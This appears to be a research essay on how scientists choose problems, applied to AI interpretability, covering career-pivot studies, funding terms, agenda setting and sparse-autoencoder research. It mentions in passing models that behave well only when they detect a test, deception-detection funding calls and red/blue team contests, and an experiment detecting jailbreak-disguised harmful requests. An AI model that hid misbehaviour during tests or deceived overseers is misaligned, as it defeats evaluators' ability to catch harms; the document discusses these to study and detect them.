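Other studies link a change of direction with greater success. Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, analysed 14,726 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers. They compared each physicist's first eight papers with the last eight, looking at their topics and the citations they received within two years of publication. Physicists who had changed direction more were more likely to have increased their citations. The correlation was 0.78 across groups of physicists with similar amounts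 of change, though a correlation between groups can be high even when individual careers vary widely. Those who changed direction were no slower to publish, after the team adjusted for their total number of papers.

Yu and colleagues warn that their sample favours survivors, because it excludes physicists who tried a new area and failed to publish enough. They also infer that most large changes of research area happened in small steps over a career. This removes much of the conflict with Hill and colleagues, who compare each paper with its author's work from the previous three years. A physicist could move far from their original area through a series of small pivots without ever writing a paper that counts as a large pivot.

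*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) is the study closest to interpretability. It followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in the decade before neural networks came to dominate the field. A language model scored how closely each researcher's papers in a given year resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. After 2012, researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers, but those papers were cited less. A score 10 points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower.

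Researchers who stuck to their old topics faced almost no citation penalty for papers published between 2013 and 2015, but the penalty then grew until 2022. The declining popularity of their topics explained only about a fifth of this penalty. Prolific researchers and those in long-standing teams were slower to change topics, perhaps because they had the most output to lose.

The evidence is firmer for output than for citations. In a further test, Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013 but differed in how much they changed direction afterwards. On average, the more persistent researcher in each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was about one point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This weakens the case for switching but doesn't refute it, because a test that gives each person a single label for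 a whole decade can easily miss a modest effect.

Career stage may also matter. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that highly productive scientists switched topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later. This doesn't necessarily mean that switching harms young scientists, because people also leave topics where they are making no progress. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation was associated with 25.7% more impact per paper. The benefit shrank with experience but never became a disadvantage at the career stages studied. Many interpretability researchers are new to research, so these results give them some reason to build up expertise before switching topics. But biomedicine did not go through a change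 like the one Bao and colleagues studied, in which much of the old expertise lost its value within a few years.

### A new idea in a familiar area

Foster and colleagues measured whether an idea was new to the field, while Hill and colleagues measured whether a topic was new to the researcher. A chemist who has studied one receptor for 20 years and discovers a new compound that acts on it makes a jump with almost no pivot. A physicist who moves into biology and repeats a standard measurement makes a large pivot but no jump. The two studies are therefore consistent, even though the chemist's paper is likely to attract more citations than usual and the physicist's fewer.

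Two further results suggest that original work benefits from a base in established knowledge. In Foster and colleagues' data, winners of the most prestigious awards more often made new links within a cluster, where an existing community was likely to notice them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that papers were especially likely to become highly cited when they combined unusual pairs of sources with otherwise conventional ones. Hill and colleagues found that large pivots tend to lack that conventional part. This is probably partly because learning a field takes time, so a researcher new to an area may have an original idea but not know which established results to connect it with.

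In interpretability, Ferrando and colleagues' study of known and unknown names combines a neglected question with a familiar technique, which is the more promising combination. The machine learning results also suggest that "familiar" shouldn't be taken too narrowly. Bao and colleagues' measure counts researchers as having moved away from their earlier work if they apply neural networks to a problem they previously studied with other methods, even though they keep their knowledge of the problem. An interpretability researcher would make the equivalent move by giving up a favourite method while continuing to study, say, why models make up facts.

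### Funders that tolerate failure

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his past research. They advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques it produced. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended if he hadn't gotten strong results in time.

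*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tests whether the terms of funding affect how much risk scientists take. It compares investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large research charity, with scientists who depended on NIH grants. The institute appoints investigators for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change projects freely. The first review is lenient, and investigators submit only their five best papers. If the institute ends an appointment, it funds the investigator for two more years. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project, and renewal depends heavily on results.

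The Howard Hughes Medical Institute doesn't choose its investigators at random, so Azoulay and colleagues needed a comparison group of similar quality. They used scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, and gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the investigators'. According to a summary on the Guild of Scientific Troubadours blog (2009), the study included 73 investigators and 393 prize winners, along with 92 holders of a special NIH award for promising work.

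Howard Hughes support was associated with 39% more papers overall, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations, relative to the prize winners. The investigators also published 35% more "flops", papers that were cited less than even their least cited work from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take the extra flops as a sign of riskier bets, but they may just reflect the extra papers. If total output rose by 39%, then the proportion of flops hardly changed, while the proportion of papers in the top 1% rose by about 41%. The papers' keywords are better evidence of exploration, because the investigators' keywords were more novel than those of the comparison group and changed more after the appointment.

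The science blog Nintil calls the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the model would work beyond a small elite. Azoulay is also unsure whether it would. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute may have chosen scientists whose promise didn't show in their publication records. Its investigators may also have had more money, better students and more prestige, which could raise their citations even if they took no more risks.

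*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) offers one reason why funders don't tolerate failure everywhere. In its economic model, nobody outside a project can see how risky it was or how hard the scientist worked, so a failure might mean that the scientist tried something difficult or did very little. If the community rewards only success, scientists work hard but choose safe projects. If it also protects those who fail, they are freer to take risks but have less reason to work hard. A funder that already trusts its scientists to work hard can be more lenient, which may be why the Howard Hughes terms suit an elite.

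On this reasoning, a company laboratory should find it easier than an outside funder to support risky interpretability projects, because its managers can look at the code and experiments and so can better tell an ambitious failure from a lazy one. A newcomer with a few months to produce a paper that might lead to a job has good reason to choose a project that is likely to work. James Evans, one of Foster's co-authors, suggests in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* that institutions could reward groups instead of individuals, or fund people independently of their projects so that they can spread the risk. Either change would help the newcomer more than encouragement to take risks.

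### How long recognition takes

Wang and colleagues examined the research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines and followed their citations over the long term. They treated a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Each new pair counted for more if the two journals were far apart:

novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals).

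Two journals are similar if papers tend to cite them alongside the same other journals. In one example, Peter Klein, then a Howard Hughes investigator, and his colleagues connected research on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, with research on how cells switch genes on and off. They discovered how the drug acts on cells, and their result also pointed to a possible cancer treatment. Their paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 possible pairs, and nine of these pairs were new.

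Highly novel papers were more likely than others to reach the top 1% by citations in the long run, but their citation counts also varied more. According to a VoxEU summary, they were significantly more likely to be big hits only from the fourth year after publication, and moderately novel papers needed at least nine years. The measure probably makes novel work look somewhat more successful than it is, because it counts a new combination only if someone reuses it within three years, which leaves out ideas that nobody took up. Wang and colleagues checked their main results against other versions of the measure.

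The delay also affects Foster and colleagues' break-even calculation, because they counted citations over only three years. If new links and new chemicals also gain recognition slowly, as new combinations of journals do, a longer count would show higher rewards for risky work, and jumps could break even at a success rate below 0.65 times the safe rate. We can't calculate how far below, because the two studies define novelty differently.

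Evaluators seem to treat novelty differently at different stages. Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment at an American medical school in which reviewers systematically scored highly novel research proposals lower. Bao and colleagues' literature review reports similar caution among grant panels but notes that journal reviewers and editors have favoured novel manuscripts. LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016), another summary of the 2001 data, seems to conflict with the journal finding, since highly novel papers appeared in journals with an Impact Factor 18% lower than those of comparable papers. That gap doesn't prove that leading journals rejected the papers, because scientists may not have submitted unusual work to them or may have preferred a specialised journal. Reviewers can also have good reasons for caution. One scientist told Inside Science that step-by-step progress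 is sometimes more important than disruptive innovation.

A four-year delay would be serious in interpretability, because the models researchers used to test a method could be obsolete before the method gained recognition. Anyone who hires or funds researchers based on recent citations would tend to overlook such work. Novel papers also earned their extra citations mostly from other disciplines. Similarly, engineers who monitor deployed models might see the value of a novel interpretability method before interpretability researchers do, and they may use it without ever publishing a paper that cites it.

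Citations measure attention, which may not track safety value. A popular technique can lead to hundreds of papers without affecting any decision about a real model, while a dull method may prevent a serious failure if one company adopts it. Neglected safety problems also have fewer researchers to cite the results. Scientists who switched to COVID-19 from distant fields in 2020 could expect fewer highly cited papers, but that was not a reason to avoid studying the disease.

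The break-even formula would still work if *c* stood for a successful project's safety benefit instead of its citations. A project with a one-in-ten chance of success would then be worth attempting if its success would bring more than ten times the benefit of a project that was certain to succeed and needed the same resources. Citation records don't measure safety benefit, and they contain almost nothing about failed projects.

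## Who and what sets the agenda in interpretability?

Interpretability researchers get research problems from the work of company labs, published lists of open problems, mentors, courses, and funders' calls for proposals. Free models and tools make some of these problems much easier to take up, and reviewers influence which results will help a career. No published study seems to have measured how much each of these influences matters, for instance by asking researchers which projects they considered and why they rejected the others. The evidence is mainly the lists, teaching materials and calls themselves, and a few personal accounts. It shows what research people asked for, but rarely whether researchers would have chosen differently without those requests.

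### Company laboratories

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said he had found it depressing that everyone described neural networks as inscrutable. He changed his mind when he came across Chris Olah's work on image models, which had found neurons that responded to curves and to pictures connected with Donald Trump. Olah later became his boss at Anthropic. Olah's work gave Nanda the ambition to understand a model almost completely, though he has since given up hope of doing so.

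Companies can also influence researchers through a funder. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, published *TAIS RFP* (2025) as the detailed guide to its call for AI safety research. The section on monitoring models with probes recommends an Anthropic post that explains why the topic matters. The same section cites many other studies, so Open Philanthropy might have included the topic without the post.

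The companies' greatest advantage is access to their own models. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations. Outsiders can get these only for open models, whose developers have published the weights. Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that researchers often justify interpretability by the dangers of the most powerful models, but those models are often proprietary and so hard for outsiders to analyze this way.

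Anthropic's researchers could trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and suppress test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they work for the company that makes those models. Academics can send prompts to the same models but can't examine their internals. Research into what causes a particular commercial model's behavior is therefore left mostly to employees of the company that sells it.

Sharkey and colleagues discuss private companies' influence on the field and raise concerns about selective publishing and conflicts of interest. A company that found something embarrassing inside its own model could leave the result unpublished, and nobody outside could repeat the analysis. It is hard to know how often this happens because unpublished results leave little public trace. Several of the review's authors worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so these concerns come partly from insiders.

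### Published lists of problems

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) grouped projects for newcomers under headings such as toy language models, circuits "in the wild", algorithmic problems, and superposition (the packing of more concepts into a network than it has neurons). These headings describe kinds of model and phenomenon, not ways an AI system could cause harm. That was reasonable when researchers understood so little about language models, but someone who picked a problem from the list would usually have started from what they could analyse.

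At least some readers used the list to find problems to work on. One of them made the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* so that people could scan all the problems in one place, find collaborators and avoid duplicating projects. This reader also wanted to sort the problems by difficulty, which is sensible for a beginner and favours tractable problems. Nanda told the audience of his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* that it was partly an advertisement for the list. None of this shows how many of the 200 problems people worked on, or how many of those projects they would have started without the list.

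The 2025 list by Sharkey and colleagues came instead from about 30 researchers at 18 organisations. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, combined their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that also paid for the work. A group this large is less likely to reproduce one person's taste. But its members already specialised in mechanistic interpretability, so they were unlikely to conclude that a safety problem needed some other kind of research.

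In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, which also paid for the list, invited proposals for interpretability research. The call concentrates on deception, which is much narrower than the list, and Schmidt Sciences could have chosen that topic for other reasons, so the shared funding does not show that the list shaped the call.

### Mentors and free tools

Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 study of known and unknown names combined several influences. It was a MATS mentoring project, used free SAEs, and had Nanda as one of its four authors. Three of the four later helped develop a method for detecting invented names while a model is still writing a long answer. Orgad and colleagues cite this method as an example of useful work. A mentoring project of a few months may have started a longer line of research, though the three may already have been interested in the subject and might have pursued it without the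 programme.

Nanda also contributed to Sharkey and colleagues' list, and in 2022 he and Joseph Bloom released TransformerLens, a free software library for inspecting language models. A newcomer could choose a problem from Nanda's own list, study it with his software and have him as a co-author. If someone involved in the lists, the software and the papers misjudges which problems matter, the same mistake can appear in several of them, and a newcomer could easily take this for independent agreement. The records show that Nanda was involved at each stage, but not how many people changed their plans because of him.

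Free tools also affect who does the work. Orgad and colleagues note that using interpretability methods requires understanding a model's internals and learning specialised software, which discourages people outside the field. A library removes some of this effort for someone who already knows how a language model works, but it is much less help to a doctor who wants to know why a model suggested a diagnosis.

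### A course that starts with the smallest model

Bau Lab's *Finding a Good Research Question* comes from a course taught by David Bau's research group at Northeastern University. It adapts a checklist from clinical medicine, which asks whether a question is feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant. To check feasibility, students follow four steps:

1. Choose a class of behaviour, such as factual recall or reasoning.
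2. Find prompts that reliably produce it in a frontier model, one of the most capable available, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.
3. Find the smallest open model that shows the same behaviour. The course suggests the Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which come in several sizes.
4. Look inside that model for "signs of life", using probes, attention patterns and activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see what changes.

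Students use a small model because they will repeat their experiments many times, which is far easier with one billion parameters than with 70 billion. If the first few hours turn up nothing, students have lost little time, and the course gives three possible explanations: the tools are wrong, the hypothesis is wrong, or current methods can't interpret the behaviour.

The name-recognition question would pass easily. But choosing the smallest model can make results look stronger than they would in other models, and Ferrando and colleagues' steering did work best in their smallest model. The course tells students to check whether their findings hold in other models, but only after they have chosen the problem.

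Each step also removes some problems that matter for safety. The third step excludes behaviours that depend on the abilities of the largest models, because such behaviours won't appear in small models. These probably include much long-term planning and skilled deception. At the fourth step, students may drop a dangerous behaviour because its computation is spread across the network.

The second step removes rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of prompts, a student who tries *n* prompts will see it at least once with probability

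1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a model does something harmful on one prompt in a million. A student who tries 10,000 typical prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The behaviour could still occur every day in a product that answers many millions of prompts. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would be even harder to catch, because trying more prompts that look like tests would not help.

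Researchers can avoid some of these limits with a small model organism, which shows the behaviour reliably and so passes the second and third steps. But a planted flaw may look different inside the network from one that develops by accident.

The course tries to widen the range of questions. It pairs doctoral students from outside AI with graduate students in machine learning, because a lawyer or biologist may know which concepts matter in their field. According to Bau Lab, current interpretability questions matter mainly to machine learning researchers. The course warns that the most interesting phenomena may be the hardest to study, and tells students to ask what would change if they answered their question completely. These instructions could lead a team to a more important problem, but the team would still need a version of it that appears in a small open model.

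### What funders ask for

In 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) divided the field into 21 areas, starred its favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for the others. Of the seven areas under "model transparency", it starred only the use of interpretability and related techniques on realistic tasks. Open Philanthropy explained that such applications had been limited so far, with few cases in which interpretability did better than methods that ignore a model's internals. It did not say how much of the $40 million would go to interpretability.

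Open Philanthropy also starred research on estimating how often a model will produce a rare output, a problem that the Bau Lab's steps tend to rule out. It wanted methods that use the structure of the model's activations and work even when the probability is too small to measure by trying prompts. Researchers can start such a project without having observed the harmful behaviour. A funder can therefore support work on a question that a student with a few months and a small model would sensibly avoid.

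Open Philanthropy also set conditions on how applicants tested their methods. A team with plenty of labelled examples had to compare its probe with a model fine-tuned on the same labels. With few labels, the right baseline might be a model prompted to do the classification. A probe that performed worse than the baseline could still be useful if combining the two worked better than the baseline alone. The conditions were looser for toy models, which are small networks built to imitate one aspect of a larger one. Applicants had to explain why the phenomenon they were modelling was important or what they would learn from the model about neural networks, and Open Philanthropy preferred projects that would eventually connect with real language models.

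Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank the most important research directions. This bias is hard to avoid because evaluators need some knowledge of a topic to judge a proposal, but it gives applicants a reason to stay close to the evaluators' interests.

In 2026, Schmidt Sciences issued a narrower call, offering between $300,000 and $1 million per project for work on detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and steering them away from it. It wanted tools that outperform baselines with no access to the model's weights, and it also welcomed negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats interpretability-based steering. It excluded research on training SAEs unless applicants also tested the effect on monitoring or steering, and general-purpose auditing techniques unless the project explicitly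 measured their effect on deception.

The six selection criteria include fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact and cost effectiveness, but not novelty as such. A project that applied a familiar probe to realistic deception could therefore score well. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* also describes a related competition in which red teams compete with blue teams that try to detect deceptive reasoning. The blue teams don't know in advance which behaviours to look for, so they can't design a method around one known flaw, which is a common weakness of tests on model organisms.

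Calls reach researchers through their employers as well as through specialist websites. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), dated 25 March, passed the interpretability call on to the university's science faculty, so a biologist or physicist there could have learned of the funding without following the field. It is not known whether anyone changed direction as a result. Myers's study of NIH calls gives reason for doubt, because those calls mostly attracted scientists already doing similar work. Similarly, an SAE researcher could qualify for the Schmidt programme by adding an experiment on deception. The researcher's main interest would stay the same, but the experiment could still produce useful evidence about whether the method works.

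Schmidt Sciences also ran the Science of Trustworthy AI programme that same year, with grants of up to $5 million for understanding and controlling risks from frontier AI. The programme covers much more than interpretability, so its budget can't be counted as interpretability funding. The 2025 and 2026 calls don't divide their money between interpretability agendas, and philanthropic grants don't include what companies spend on their own teams.

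### What reviewers reward

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability lacks agreed criteria for success more than it lacks new methods. They say conferences can accept a paper because its method is new, without asking what anyone could do with it, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering" even if it has more potential impact. A researcher who wants to publish therefore has little reason to spend extra months showing that a method works in practice.

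Other machine learning researchers face similar incentives, but they usually have to improve on an established benchmark, which gives them quick evidence of whether a method works. Interpretability researchers have no benchmark that most of the field accepts. They can compare a new method only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues describe as "grading on a curve". A method could outperform those others and still do worse than a simple baseline.

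Their evidence about reviewers comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. The workshop had advertised its interest in practical uses, so its submissions were probably more practical than interpretability papers in general. But one objection was enough for a paper to count. If three reviewers judged each paper independently, each would need to flag only about 8% of papers to produce this figure, since 1 − 0.92³ ≈ 0.22. The figure is based on reviewers' opinions of finished papers, so it does not show why the researchers chose those problems or whether incentives were responsible.

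Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work *actionable* if its insights inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. By actions they mean decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They use two measures. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to exact instructions for changing a model. *Validation* is how well the evidence shows that the action is useful, from an untested proposal to a systematic test of outcomes outside interpretability.

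A study can be concrete but poorly validated if it proposes a detailed procedure that nobody has tried. The reverse is hard to imagine, because researchers can't test an action they haven't specified. Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiment is quite concrete because it specifies which direction to add and where. Its validation is weaker, because it changed how often the model declined to answer but didn't show that a user would be better off.

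Some influential work scores low on both measures. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that the multi-layer perceptrons in a language model act as a memory, in which certain patterns in the text retrieve stored information. They recommended no specific action, but other researchers later built on the idea to locate facts inside models and edit them. Orgad and colleagues, who include Geva, use this example to show that exploratory work is essential. It also shows the danger of applying their measures too strictly, because a reviewer who insisted on a tested application would have had grounds to reject the 2021 paper.

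They answer this objection by saying that actionability should be a yardstick, and that not all work has to be actionable straight away. David Bau argues for curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful, and they say they do not disagree. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves reviewers with the difficult decision of whether to exempt exploratory papers. Almost any author could claim the exemption by describing a paper as exploratory, but without it conferences may lose some of the ideas that later applications need.

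Another objection is that safety should be the only goal that counts, because research that improves a model's performance could also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Orgad and colleagues prefer a standard that includes both safety and performance. Under that standard, the discovery of induction heads (components that help a model continue patterns from earlier in its text) counts as a success because it influenced the design of Mamba, a new kind of language model. That influence is a practical effect, but it doesn't make any system safer by itself. A conference that adopted the standard would reward useful interpretability research but would still have to judge separately whether the use serves safety.

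Sceptics also doubt that most interpretability research can become actionable. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of work lack decisive evidence that their methods outperform the alternatives without much extra effort. They reply that the field is young, that the models it studies have existed in their current form for only about five years, and that some applications already work. They recommend comparing interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, which is the best way to resolve this disagreement. Sharkey and colleagues also criticise the lack of such baselines, and both funders now ask for them. Reviewers could ask for them too, without deciding in advance which problems are important.

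### Where the people are

The most detailed headcount, from September 2025, is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which assigns each technical AI safety organisation to one category and estimates its full-time staff. The ten interpretability organisations have 122 people in total, about a fifth of the 604 in technical safety. More than half work at two companies, Anthropic with 40 and the interpretability company Goodfire with 29. The two university groups on the list, led by David Bau and Max Tegmark, have 17 between them.

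These figures are rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Because each organisation has only one category, all of Anthropic's 40 safety researchers count as interpretability staff, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team is counted in a miscellaneous group of 30. Several readers thought the totals were too low, and one suggested, based on past revisions, that they might leave out a third to a half of the people. The concentration in companies is probably real, but the exact proportion could easily be wrong.

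An entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that 30 to 60 full-time workers were using simple interpretability tools on concrete safety problems. That would be between a quarter and a half of McAleese's 122, but the two sources draw their boundaries differently, so the fraction means little. The full review, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) by Arb Research, also lists papers and posts under each agenda. Some of the interpretability agendas had the following numbers:

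| Agenda | Outputs listed |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding, which includes SAEs | 44 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 |
| Steering through activations | 15 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 |
| Monitoring concepts inside models | 11 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |

Only three outputs are classified as pragmatic interpretability. Much of the work on steering, lie detection and monitoring also starts from a practical problem, and including it would raise the total to 40, almost as many as sparse coding. Some of those 40 may not meet the definition, so the true number could be anywhere from three to 40. The count also ignores the size of each project. One of the three pragmatic outputs, the experiment in which teams searched for a model's hidden goal, has 35 authors.

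Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry in its review and used only public information. One commenter found that the section on another agenda listed papers under nonexistent titles. Coefficient Giving funded the review and also supports some of Orgad's co-authors. Schmidt Sciences commissioned Sharkey and colleagues' list. The same few funders pay for interpretability research and for much of the writing about what the field is doing and needs. That is a reason to want surveys of the field with other funding, though it doesn't mean that these funders influenced the conclusions.

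The review is meant partly to help new researchers see their options, so its omissions could affect what they choose. Arb Research says it tries to include early work, but that the review mostly captures problems "you can write a paper on already". The review would probably omit someone who spends a year trying to turn a vague worry about future models into a question others can study.

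## Why did so many researchers work on sparse autoencoders, and what did it yield?

Arb Research's 2025 review listed more outputs on sparse coding than on steering, lie detection and concept monitoring combined. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls SAEs the "hot topic" of the previous year and a half in mechanistic interpretability. Nobody seems to have counted the researchers involved, but several teams wrote down why they started, what they measured and why they stopped, which makes SAEs one of the field's best-documented cases of problem choice.

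### One neuron, several concepts

Work on sparse autoencoders began with a problem about neurons, the hidden units in a model's multi-layer perceptrons. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how strongly it fires. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could label the neurons and follow the model's computation directly.

Anthropic (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that interpreting a network through its individual neurons fails because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

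The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. An activation with two entries has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network could represent a third concept with a direction at an angle to both. The three concepts would then interfere with one another, though not often if they rarely occur together. On this view, researchers should label directions rather than neurons, and they need SAEs to find those directions first.

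### What the training rewards

An SAE's training loss is the squared error of its reconstruction of an activation, plus a penalty of *λ* for each active feature. A small example shows how much the choice of *λ* matters.

Take an activation *x* = (3.1, 3.9) and a dictionary with three directions. Suppose that (1, 0) stands for "bridge", (0, 1) for "San Francisco" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Golden Gate Bridge". The SAE could describe the activation in several ways:

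| Description of *x* | Squared error | Active features | Loss if *λ* = 0.5 | Loss if *λ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.82 | 0 | 24.82 | 24.82 |
| 5 × "Golden Gate Bridge" | 0.02 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 3.1 × "bridge" + 3.9 × "San Francisco" | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With a penalty of 0.5 per feature, the single feature scores better despite its small error, but with a penalty of 0.01, the pair does. The researcher chooses *λ*, so the same activation can get two different explanations, and the formula doesn't show which one matches the model's own computation.

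Researchers usually compared SAEs by plotting sparsity, measured as the average number of active features (L0), against accuracy. One measure of accuracy is how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's copies replace its real activations. Suppose a model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when researchers replace the activations with zeros, and is 2.4 with the SAE's copies. The SAE has recovered 7.6 of the 8.0 points, or 95%, but a model whose loss rose from 2.0 to 2.4 could still be much less capable.

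A third measure is how easy the features are to interpret. A language model reads text that activates a feature, writes a description of the feature, and uses that description to predict how strongly the feature will fire on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an SAE could score well on average without explaining much. Most of its features could each detect one specific pair of words, which is easy to describe, while a few uninterpretable features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction of the activations. They recommend giving more weight to features that fire often.

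They also found a weakness in the sparsity penalty. It depends only on how often features fire on average, so training can produce some features that fire on a large share of tokens, as long as others fire less. These frequent features often seem impossible to interpret. Adding an extra penalty on them largely removed the problem and made the copies only slightly less accurate.

### Why the agenda spread

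A researcher could design a new type of SAE, plot its sparsity against its accuracy, and show an improvement over the previous design. Few other parts of interpretability offered such quick feedback. The work also had an obvious next step, repeating it on a larger model. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as doing more basic science on SAEs and scaling them to larger models. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* trained an SAE on an open model with eight billion parameters and labelled the features automatically.

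Free tools let researchers study SAEs without training their own. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia offered labels for their features. The availability of SAEs influenced which models researchers chose, even in studies that tested whether SAEs were useful. AxBench, a comparison of steering methods, favoured models that already had SAEs, to reduce training costs. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) used the smallest Gemma 2 model because it had labelled SAEs and could run on one graphics processor.

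Early demonstrations were also striking. Anthropic let the public try a version of Claude with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge set artificially high. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this demonstration to give listeners an intuitive sense of what SAE features can do.

Such demonstrations are weaker evidence than they look. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. SAEs, probes and other methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The features in trained models may still be meaningful, but researchers need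 to show that an explanation is better than one they could get from an untrained network.

The strongest reason to work on SAEs was that many other problems in interpretability would become much easier if an SAE could translate any activation into a complete list of readable concepts. Some researchers hoped to go through a model's features and check for dangerous ones, an approach called "enumerative safety". A small chance of building such a tool could justify a large investment, at least until researchers had tested how close SAEs came to it.

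### Can SAE features spot a harmful request?

Smith and colleagues ran one of the clearest tests of whether SAEs are useful in 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They tested SAEs on detecting whether a user's request has a harmful purpose, even when the user disguises it with a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's safety training).

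They expected probes that used SAE features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up patterns that go with harmful requests only in the training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features should be less able to do this. If those features stood for concepts such as danger or violence, the probe should keep working when the style of the prompts changed.

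The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The training prompts included four jailbreaks, and the test prompts included two others. Both sets also contained harmless requests that looked harmful. For example, some training prompts asked how many words a dangerous-looking text contained, and some test prompts asked the model to repeat such a text in capitals.

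The score was the chance that a probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data properly. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

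The SAE's reconstruction of the activations left out some useful information. An ordinary probe trained on the reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on new prompts of a familiar kind, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. An SAE that looks accurate on average can therefore lose details that matter for a particular task.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones detected question marks. It worked because the harmless training prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team corrected this before the final comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited too. Smith and colleagues admit that they might have missed the flaw without the SAEs.

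*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a broader study, similarly reports that SAE probes sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods could find misleading patterns in the data too, which weakens the case for using SAEs to clean datasets.

### Removing knowledge and steering behaviour

Researchers also tested SAEs on *unlearning*, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Smith and colleagues cite *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), which came partly out of the MATS mentoring programme, as one of the negative results behind their decision to move away from SAEs.

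*Don't Forget It!* reported better results. It compared SAEs with RMU, an established unlearning method that retrains part of the model. RMU lowered the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 58.6% to 31.5%. Two methods that hold SAE features at chosen values lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 29.9% and 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The second method also noticeably damaged the model's general knowledge, but it still scored slightly higher than RMU on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, 0.823 to 0.807. The other SAE method scored 0.796.

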